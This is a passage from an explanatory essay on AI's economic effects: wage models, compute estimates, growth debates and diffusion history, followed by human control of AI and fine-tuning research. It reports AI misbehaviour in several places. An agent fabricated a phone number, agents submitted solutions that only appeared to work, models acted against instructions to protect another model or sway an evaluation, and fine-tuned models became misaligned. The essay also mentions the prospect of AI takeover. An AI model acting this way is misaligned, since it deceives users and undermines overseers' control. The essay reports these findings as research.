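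In the full model, workers who do bottleneck work earn the value of the compute they save, which depends on the price of compute and how much of it would take to replace them in the hardest work they can do. Workers who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise someone would replace them. So the cost of replacing workers limits wages in both kinds of work.

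Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. A group of workers could in principle separate from the rest of the economy, produce everything the old way, and earn their old wages. In a competitive market, workers as a group must therefore earn at least that much for doing other work.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because "before AGI" means an economy that uses no compute. In the table, workers in an economy with 10,000 units of compute lose nine-tenths of their pay when machines learn the second kind of work. The argument also holds only if compute and skill are the only scarce resources. If the fenced-off workers need land, they have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but workers who own no land would receive none of the rent.

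The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate work gradually, starting with whatever takes the least compute, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate some tasks, each discovery can change an occupation suddenly. Workers earn a premium while machines can't do some of their tasks, and they lose it when companies can automate the last of those tasks.

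*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions the assumption that machines can do everything. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some reasoning people find hard is easy to automate, while some physical skills people find simple are very hard to automate. If even one essential physical task stays beyond machines, people remain necessary no matter how much compute exists. If compute eventually stops growing, people remain necessary even if machines could do the task with a very large amount of compute.

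### How much compute would match human work

Restrepo puts the capacity of the economy's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Machine compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to match 8 billion brains at the low estimate, or 8 million-fold at the high one. Under Restrepo's formula, labor could still earn up to half of all income at that point. If compute then grew another hundredfold, the limit would fall to about 1%.

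The 10²¹ figure is an estimate for early 2023 and is now much too low. Current AI data centers perform very roughly a trillion operations a second per watt, so a one-gigawatt campus performs about 10²¹, as much as Restrepo's total for the entire economy. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such a campus costs about $41 billion. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), US investment in data centers and their equipment exceeds its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, or about $440 billion a year. That would pay for ten such campuses a year.

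The United States alone may therefore be adding ten times Restrepo's total each year. The world's installed compute is probably between 10²² and 10²³ operations a second, so it would still have to grow 800-fold to 8,000-fold at the low estimate for the brain. If compute doubled every year, that would take 10 to 13 years. The high estimate for the brain would add almost seven years.

Planned construction falls well short of this. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. With today's chips, those data centers would supply less than 1/400 of the computation needed, although chips will improve. The comparison is crude, since an AI system might need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

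### Byrnes's trilemma

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks what would happen to the price of the chips, electricity and robots that make up an AI worker. He finds that standard economics supports two opposite answers, each with a long track record.

- **No lump of labor.** When the number of workers grows, people find new productive things for them to do, so labor keeps its value. If this applies to AI workers, their price stays high.
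- **Experience curves.** When demand for a manufactured product grows, companies build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply. If this applies to AI workers, their price falls.

If both are true, the supply of AI workers and the demand for them keep growing. Companies profit from building more AI workers whenever the price is well above the cost of production, and entrepreneurs, some of them AI systems, profit from finding new uses for them whenever the price is low. Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year, which contradicts a third principle, that economies don't grow anywhere near that fast. He calls this a trilemma because at most two of the three principles can hold.

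Some arithmetic shows why he takes such growth seriously. At the low estimate for the brain, a one-gigawatt campus could run 100,000 AI workers. If each earned $50 an hour around the clock, the campus would take in about $44 billion a year, more than it cost to build. Owners who reinvested everything could double the number of AI workers every year if they could get the chips and the power. At the high estimate, the campus could run only 1,000 workers and would take in about $0.4 billion a year, barely enough to pay for its electricity.

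Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at 2025 prices, and less later. At that price, people who had to compete with it could not earn enough to eat, though they might live on investments or government income. Restrepo expects no such collapse in the price of AI labor.

One is the amount of compute a worker needs. At Restrepo's low estimate of the brain's compute, each AI worker needs about $410,000 worth of data center. Spread over five years of continuous use, with electricity added, that comes to about $10 an hour. Byrnes's guess therefore implies that AGI needs less than a hundredth of that much compute.

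Restrepo and Byrnes also differ on where the supply of compute comes from. In Restrepo's model, it grows at a pace set from outside the model, regardless of whether building more would be profitable. Each new unit adds as much to output as the one before, so its price in terms of goods settles above zero. Byrnes starts from manufacturers who keep building compute as long as they can sell it for more than it costs to make. Adding such manufacturers to Restrepo's model would at first speed up growth, because the extra compute would still be just as useful. The price would fall toward the cost of production only once something else ran short, such as land, energy or good ideas for using more AI.

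Restrepo's model does not save ordinary growth rates either. Output in it grows as fast as compute, so an economy whose compute doubled every year would eventually double its output every year. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster still:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β at 2, compute growth of 10% a year gives output growth of 15%. Restrepo emphasizes that this is not an explosion unless compute itself explodes, and his model does not try to predict whether it will.

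Byrnes's argument assumes free markets, the rule of law and AI systems that do not seize power. He doubts all three assumptions, and he mainly expects an AI takeover that would make wages irrelevant.

### The case for steady growth

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the best-known case against a sudden explosion in growth. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but gradually. In slides for a talk of the same title, he shows that average income in the United States has grown by 2.0% a year since 1880, a rate that did not visibly change with the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors or the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him comparing a desktop computer with the best machines of the early 1970s.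 The desktop is about 100 million times as powerful, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

Jones explains this with "weak links", his term for bottlenecks. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 because of a faulty seal, and good parts elsewhere could not make up for it. Similarly, a faster computer is little help to a researcher who has not yet decided what to calculate.

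The simplest version of the argument assumes fixed proportions. Suppose that each unit of output takes one hour of work on each of ten tasks, and that 100 workers divide themselves equally among the tasks, producing ten units an hour. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do them instantly and for free. If the displaced workers can't learn the tenth task, output stays at ten units an hour, because only ten people are doing that task. If they all learn it, output rises to 100 units an hour. Automating 90% of the work therefore raises output at most tenfold.

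A tenfold rise in output is still large, and its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. Spread over a century, it adds about 2.3% a year, which is similar to ordinary growth. Over 20 years, it adds about 12% a year. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise before the last tasks are automated, but they keep growth steady only if automation is slow.

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that can reproduce the steady growth of the past. The economist Matt Clancy explains a simple version in *The Great Inflection*, his debate with Besiroglu. Inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them essential. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the rest. But inventions also get harder, so every task takes 1% more hours than the year before. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth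 explodes only if automation speeds up greatly or if machines take over every task.

In a 2023 debate, Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10–20%. They defined explosive growth as growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century for at least ten years, and assumed that AI could do most or all human work. Besiroglu argues that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed costly changes around them, whereas a system that can do anything a person can do could automate many tasks at once. He also expects investors to target whatever is holding output back, because fixing it will be profitable. Clancy answers that investors have always had this incentive and that growth never sped up.

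Clancy's answer relies on a record of partial automation, which provides little evidence about what happens when the last tasks are automated. Even in the 2019 model, automating those tasks could cause explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to put numbers on the argument. Much depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the tasks come in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, no task is essential. If a group of tasks now accounts for a share s of all costs, and machines become infinitely good at them while everything else stays the same, then

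new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. For all mental work that people could do remotely, Jones and Tonetti use a share of one-third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by a little under a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it rises by half, and with σ at 0.75 it more than triples.

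These gains are much smaller than tenfold partly because the displaced workers stay idle in this calculation. The long-run simulations let them move to other work and let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so by that point the model no longer describes a real economy.

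The same simulations produce opposite outcomes for workers, depending on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, all income goes to the owners of capital, much as in Restrepo's model. If people must always do even 3% of the tasks, labor's share of income eventually rises to 100%, because the machines' output becomes so plentiful that it is worth almost nothing. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last task left to people will be checking the machines' work.

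Jones and Tonetti describe their figures as preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in which years, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to disagreement about bottlenecks. Forecasts also depend on when automation arrives. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, higher than in their March draft, but expects at least 30%, predicting that automation will come sooner.

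### Radiologists

Radiologists are the standard example of a bottleneck that protects workers. Software can now read chest X-rays better than they can, including for uncommon diseases, according to research described in Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*. Yet radiologists' numbers and pay have risen since Hinton's failed prediction. Reading scans is only part of their job; they also talk to patients, work with other doctors and judge whether something unusual on a scan needs treatment.

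Software could take over three-quarters of a radiologist's working time without reducing the number of radiologists hospitals need, if cheaper and faster scans led doctors to order four times as many scans. Jones argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the remaining tasks become the scarce ones. By contrast, he expects Uber drivers' wages to fall, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

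Another, less reassuring explanation is that the tasks in a job are linked. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell describes someone who has to write an email and then discuss its subject on a call. An AI could write the email, but she would have to study it before the call, so it is quicker to write it herself. The AI saves no time until it can also handle the call, and then it replaces both tasks at once. Trammell expects such links to delay the effects of AI and then make them more sudden. A radiologist who has to explain a scan to a surgeon may need to read it anyway. If so, steady employment now does not mean that the job will shrink gradually later.

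### The effect on growth so far

Furman estimates that data center construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices also led people to spend more, and he estimates that the two effects together have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare what happened with a simulation in which the boom never started.

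The effect is small compared with the spending because American companies import most of the equipment. Investment above trend has reached 1.3% of GDP, but imports, which add nothing to domestic output, account for about 1 percentage point of that. Higher interest rates also held back other spending, such as home building. Furman warns that this is only one model.

His estimate covers companies' spending on AI but not what AI helps people produce. He sees early signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI.

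Even economists who don't expect explosive growth differ widely in their forecasts for the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

Small effects today fit the bottleneck account, but they would also be likely in the early years of a much larger change. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do all the work or people always keep some of it. National growth figures would therefore be a poor early warning of the larger change. Tracking which tasks still limit output, and how much compute they require, would be more useful.

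## The slow spread of new technologies

A machine that could remove a bottleneck raises output only once people use it, and this has usually taken a long time. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in the early 1880s, but electricity did little to raise the productivity of American factories until the 1920s. If AI follows the same pattern, people will have decades to adjust. Whether it does depends on why factory owners took so long and how much of that delay general-purpose AI removes.

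### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of slow diffusion. He was trying to explain a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, and argued that both needed so many other changes that a long delay before productivity rose was normal.

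*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the steam-powered factory system that had to change. One large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. A broken shaft stopped work in the whole room, and a broken engine could stop work in the whole factory.

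Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and a few put a motor on every machine. This last arrangement, called *unit drive*, became the norm only in the 1920s.

Giving each group of machines a motor typically saved 20–25% of the coal, but fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production. The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Once no machine needed a shaft, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been, and buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer had to support heavy equipment. Manufacturers reported in 1901 that electric drive often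 raised output by 20–30% or more with the same workers, machines and floor space. Yet most factories took another two decades to switch.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, blame the delay largely on old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory has running costs of $90 per product. A new electric factory would have running costs of $75, but construction would add $20, for a total of $95. The owner has no reason to replace the steam factory until it wears out. A new steam factory would then cost $110 per product, so the electric one would be cheaper.

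Electricity from utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because political changes let utilities largely escape regulation by towns and build regional networks. When investment boomed in the 1920s, many firms built new plants around unit drive. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital combined grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

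Higher wages were a cause alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and factory wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong new reason to get more out of each worker. The delay of about 40 years therefore depended on wages, electricity prices and the age of the factories, as well as on how long people took to learn what electric motors were useful for.

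Computers do not seem to have spread much faster. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David found that the role of computers among business equipment grew at almost the same rate as the use of motors that drove individual machines or groups of machines had grown between 1899 and 1914.

### The productivity J-curve

While firms reorganize around a new technology, official statistics can make them look less productive than they are. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and then ten of them spend a year working out better ways to run the firm. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%, although everyone worked as hard as before and the firm now owns something valuable. Statisticians count a new machine as an investment, but they mostly do not count new procedures or trained staff as one.

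If the better procedures then raise output to 115, the statistics count the whole increase as higher productivity because they left out the investment that produced part of it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) names this pattern after the shape of the error over time, which dips below zero and then rises above it. The error disappears in the long run, once firms stop building up these unrecorded assets faster than usual.

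*The Productivity J-Curve* uses stock prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a firm buys $1 million worth of computers and investors then value the firm at $3 million more, the extra $2 million may reflect the training and new procedures that came with the computers. After adjusting for hidden investments related to computer hardware and software, the 2021 version of the paper puts the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official figure. The method assumes that share prices are right, so it will overestimate hidden investment if investors are too optimistic about a technology.

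Given the J-curve, disappointing productivity figures in a technology's early years are weak evidence against it. They are not evidence in its favor either, because a technology that never raises productivity would also start with a dip. David, who was optimistic about computers, warned that firms can spend years on methods that turn out to be dead ends.

### Building applications

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages by which AI moves from the laboratory into the economy: *invention* (developing new AI methods), *innovation* (turning methods into products), *adoption* (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and *diffusion* (the technology spreading more widely as firms, habits and laws change to fit).

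Between invention and innovation, developers have to build applications and learn things about the work that nobody has written down. Before adoption, someone has to satisfy regulators and test products wherever mistakes would have serious consequences. Diffusion then takes time because firms have to reorganize. General-purpose AI might shorten some of these delays because, unlike a motor, it can do some of the work needed to bring it into use.

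In April 2026, CRUX, a project of 17 researchers including Narayanan and Kapoor, asked an AI agent to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill out Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple then took ten days to approve it. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only about $25 went to building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

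The agent made two errors. It could not find login details the researchers had already given it, so they had to step in, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. The researchers had spent about eight hours setting up the agent, and Apple's rules required a person to approve the final release. This was a single attempt at an easy app, so it indicates what an agent can do under good conditions but not how often it would succeed.

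The agent's 45 minutes of work came to about 0.3% of the time it took to get the app approved. An agent ten times as fast would have gotten the app approved only 40 minutes sooner. Faster building could even make the wait longer if agents submit thousands of apps and Apple reviews them no faster. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about this a month before they published.

Agents can also write large programs quickly. In January 2026, an engineer at the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser, and they wrote over a million lines of code in a week. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for customers, so making an application reliable may now be the slow part of building it.

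### Learning how a firm works and reorganizing it

Much of the knowledge in an organization is not written down. An experienced clerk may know which suppliers deliver late, or which rule everyone ignores and why. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to gather such knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies, which would prevent those companies from applying what they learn at one firm to the next.

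General-purpose AI could shorten this delay considerably. Models that work out the rules of unfamiliar games and can keep notes from practice might learn a firm's procedures in a similar way. The AI Futures Project treats social knowledge like any other skill, limited mainly by how much a system can learn from the data it has, and notes that ChatGPT was having a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025. Even if each firm must teach its own system, a thousand firms can do so at the same time. But a system can learn from experience only as fast as the results come in, and a firm may not find out for a year whether a supplier was a good choice.

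The AI Futures Project also argues that AI needs less reorganization than earlier technologies did, because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Factory owners could also avoid reorganizing by connecting an electric motor to the old shafts, but they gained little from it. Driving the machinery probably accounted for only about 5% of a factory's costs, so even free power would have saved no more than that. By contrast, if wages are half of a firm's costs and AI could do all the work for a tenth of the price, costs would fall by 45% without any redesign.

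That calculation requires a system that can do whole jobs, and none of the models in Epoch AI's recent tests met the standard for an employee. A firm using current systems has to decide which parts of each job to hand over and who checks the results, so it can't avoid reorganizing.

The history of the personal computer suggests that generality can delay a new technology's benefits. In the 1970s, firms began to buy computers built for a single task, such as word processing. By the late 1980s, these had largely been replaced by general-purpose machines, which users had to adapt to each task. According to David, the new machines made documents look better but did little to change how groups of people worked together. Unlike a personal computer, an AI system could do much of the adapting itself. Managers and staff would still have to agree on who does what, and people whose jobs are at risk have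 little reason to agree quickly.

Physical equipment adds to the delay. An accounting firm can switch to AI without replacing its building, but a factory owner with working machines has to decide whether replacing them is worthwhile, as the owners of steam factories did. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI will meet more barriers in industry, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help overcome them.

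### Testing, liability and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used modern AI methods.

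A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why institutions are careful. The medical software company Epic sold it to hospitals. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

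A capable AI system might have spotted this mistake in the design, and AI could shorten testing in other ways, for example by simulating unusual cases. But it can't replace trials in real conditions. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. Many copies of the system can work through these cases at once, but if harm takes a year to appear, the trial takes at least a year. Societies also limit how many people researchers may experiment on.

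The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, but that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Caution also varies among AI companies. In 2025, the chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the AI Futures Project describes as untested. Its developer briefly took it offline, and millions of people kept using it afterward.

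These examples are good evidence that people will quickly adopt AI as an adviser. They are weaker evidence that people will quickly let AI work alone, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still makes the decision and is still liable for it. That is partly why doctors could start using it without waiting for their hospitals. A hospital that let AI treat patients by itself would take on the liability, so it would want the lengthy tests that the doctors skipped.

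Regulation also delays adoption in fields such as medical devices, and much product-safety law does not fit a system without a single purpose. AI can prepare an application in minutes, but regulators still have to judge the evidence. They might use AI for that too. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, 51% of government employees used AI every day or several times a week. Governments can also change the rules, as they did for American electric utilities, so the delay could shrink quickly if voters and politicians wanted it to.

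### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of AI use give very different figures because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function, and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the latest figure. Gallup asked employees how often they use AI in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers AI's effect on company profits.

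| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US workplaces that use AI in any business function | 25% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

The Census figure is low partly because most businesses are small and small businesses use AI less. If a town has nine shops with ten workers each and a factory with 110 workers, and only the factory uses AI, then only 10% of the town's businesses use AI, but the factory employs 55% of its workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of Census data from around the end of 2025, found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

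Estimates of AI adoption also depend on the survey questions. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census survey with one by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which firms employing 78% of workers used AI. Counting workers instead of firms explains only a small part of the gap between the two surveys, so the rest must come from differences in the questions and the respondents.

McKinsey's figure can be higher than the Census Bureau's because McKinsey surveys a different set of companies, in many countries. McKinsey's question also counts any effect on profit, so even a company that saved 0.1% would qualify. Even so, most companies in the survey reported no effect. The J-curve would predict this for a period when firms are still paying for training and new procedures, but it would also happen if AI were not very useful to them.

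None of these surveys measures how much of the work AI does. The Census Bureau asks about 15 business functions, such as marketing and customer service (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), and 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer. The Bureau counts a workplace as a user even if AI does only 1% of its work, so its 25% figure is not comparable to the 25% of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1909, ten years before the surge in productivity. AI is therefore probably at an earlier stage than motors were in 1909.

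The gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it already existed in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor used those figures to question claims that AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but they cost far more to try, and the comparison ignored how many hours people spent on each. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

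Use has grown since then. The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so older figures are hard to compare, but 25% is clearly above the 18% of a year earlier. It is also 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months before.

### AI research inside laboratories

The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research first, where most of the usual delays in adopting a technology are short. AI companies build their own tools, and their staff know the work they want to automate. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, and regulation is light. National surveys would miss the researchers at these companies because the companies employ few people. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, while three-quarters of American workplaces do not use it.

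Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that the economic effects of AI would be gradual even if researchers could speed up the invention of new methods without limit, because innovation and diffusion would still take time. That forecast is reasonable for hospitals and factories, but it is less reassuring about risk, because a company could build a dangerous system long before most firms had adopted an ordinary one. Harm can also occur during testing, as it did in the break-in at Hugging Face.

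The argument about laboratories is strongest for research with quick feedback. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run five-minute experiments on how to train a small language model. In two days, the agent cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%. An agent that had to wait ten days for each result, as the one in the CRUX experiment did, would not have finished a single experiment in that time.

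In other research that spring, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a member of the CRUX team, and his collaborators asked two agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when left alone and submitted solutions that only appeared to work. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded after people guided it. If the hardest parts of AI research continue to need such guidance, researchers' time will limit how fast AI can improve itself, even in a laboratory that adopts every new model immediately.

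## Human control of tools

People have been in charge of nearly every tool they made, and researchers who have to guide an AI agent are still in charge of it. But "people control technology" is too vague to test because it covers three abilities: *directing* a tool (getting it to do what they want), *stopping* it (switching it off or letting go of it), and *replacing* it (giving it up for something else). For example, a driver can direct a car by steering and stop it by parking, but people in a city built around cars can't easily replace them.

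### How far people controlled earlier technology

People have controlled single machines much better than whole technologies. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the old fear that technology has escaped human control. He argued that large technical systems need so much from society, such as fuel, trained staff and favorable laws, that people start to fit their goals to the system, even though machines have no will of their own. Winner called this *reverse adaptation*. For example, an agency that has built rockets for one purpose may look for other missions that need rockets. The system as a whole may then be under no one's control, even if each person in it can control their own machine.

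David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often act too late. While a technology is new, they could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs, for example, took decades to control. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators, and scientists first warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and poorer countries had until 2010 to stop producing them. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can cheaply change or abandon later.

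Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control once people depend on it. General-purpose AI makes the prediction problem worse because its developers can't list its uses in advance. The control problem depends on how soon firms come to rely on AI, so slow diffusion would leave people more time to act.

People have sometimes lost even the ability to stop things that spread by themselves. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread far more aggressively than he had planned and, by the usual estimate, reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. In 1935, Australian scientists imported about 100 cane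 toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million cane toads.

Neither the worm nor the toads needed intelligence to get out of control. Programmers stopped the worm within days because taking one copy apart showed them what all the others would do. The toads, however, changed as they spread. The fastest ones reached new territory first and bred with each other, so toads at the front now have longer legs, and the front moves several times as fast as it did in the 1950s. An agent that tries another route when something blocks it is more like the toads, because it also changes what it does.

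### Five conditions for control

Most machines have been easy to control because they met five conditions:

1. The machine has no plans of its own. A drill that hits a steel plate does not look for another way in.
2. It does one kind of thing. A dishwasher can flood a kitchen but can't empty a bank account, so its owner knows roughly what to guard against.
3. Its maker specified its behavior. An elevator's doors stay shut between floors because an engineer designed a lock to hold them. If they open, a technician can look for the faulty part.
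4. A change to one function leaves the rest alone. A mechanic who replaces a car's radio does not have to test the brakes.
5. Its operator can judge the output. Anyone can see whether a photocopy is legible.

Earlier technology did not always meet all five conditions. In a large computer program, a repair in one place often breaks something elsewhere, so programmers rerun their old tests after every change. Most people who cross a bridge can't judge whether it is safe, so they rely on engineers who can. People can therefore keep control when one condition weakens if they find a substitute for it.

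Agency removes the first condition gradually. *AGI isn't just a technology* describes agency as a spectrum, with a chess program near the low end because it chooses moves only within a game. Generality removes the second condition. The third fails because developers design the training, which then produces the behavior. Generality also threatens the fourth condition, because one network handles every subject. Generality and agency both weaken the fifth, because an operator may ask a general system for work in a field she knows nothing about, and an agent can take more steps in an hour than she could read in a day.

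An agent with "plans of its own" may have an aim that nobody gave it, or it may choose its own steps toward an aim it was given. Researchers at Anthropic have found cases that look like the first, more worrying kind, in which models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Anthropic also reports substantial progress in reducing such behavior in its earlier blackmail tests. But a person can also lose control of an agent that has no aims of its own, if it pursues an ordinary task by steps that nobody would have approved.

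### When training on one task changes others

The best evidence against the fourth condition comes from *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly, and had another language model grade the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile in ways the developers did not want). The original model gave no such answers. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

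Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these behaved normally. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class seemed to behave normally too. This suggests that the models generalized something like the apparent intent behind the examples, rather than a habit of writing bad code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got similar results from other narrow subjects, including risky financial advice and chemistry. The effect varied by question, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99. For the chemistry data, they took real questions from a public website and trained some models on the answers that readers had rated highest and others on the lowest-rated answers. Training on the lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but training on the highest-rated ones also caused some.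 Part of the effect may therefore be forgetting, in which new training of any kind overwrites some of a model's earlier safety training.

Another explanation is that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and bad examples in one subject shift it toward an unpleasant character in every subject. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes evidence for this. Training on bad advice suppressed a model's internal features linked to helpful explanation, and researchers could repair its behavior by switching those features back on.

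The damage is sometimes reversible, but developers may find it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when they told it they were bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip".

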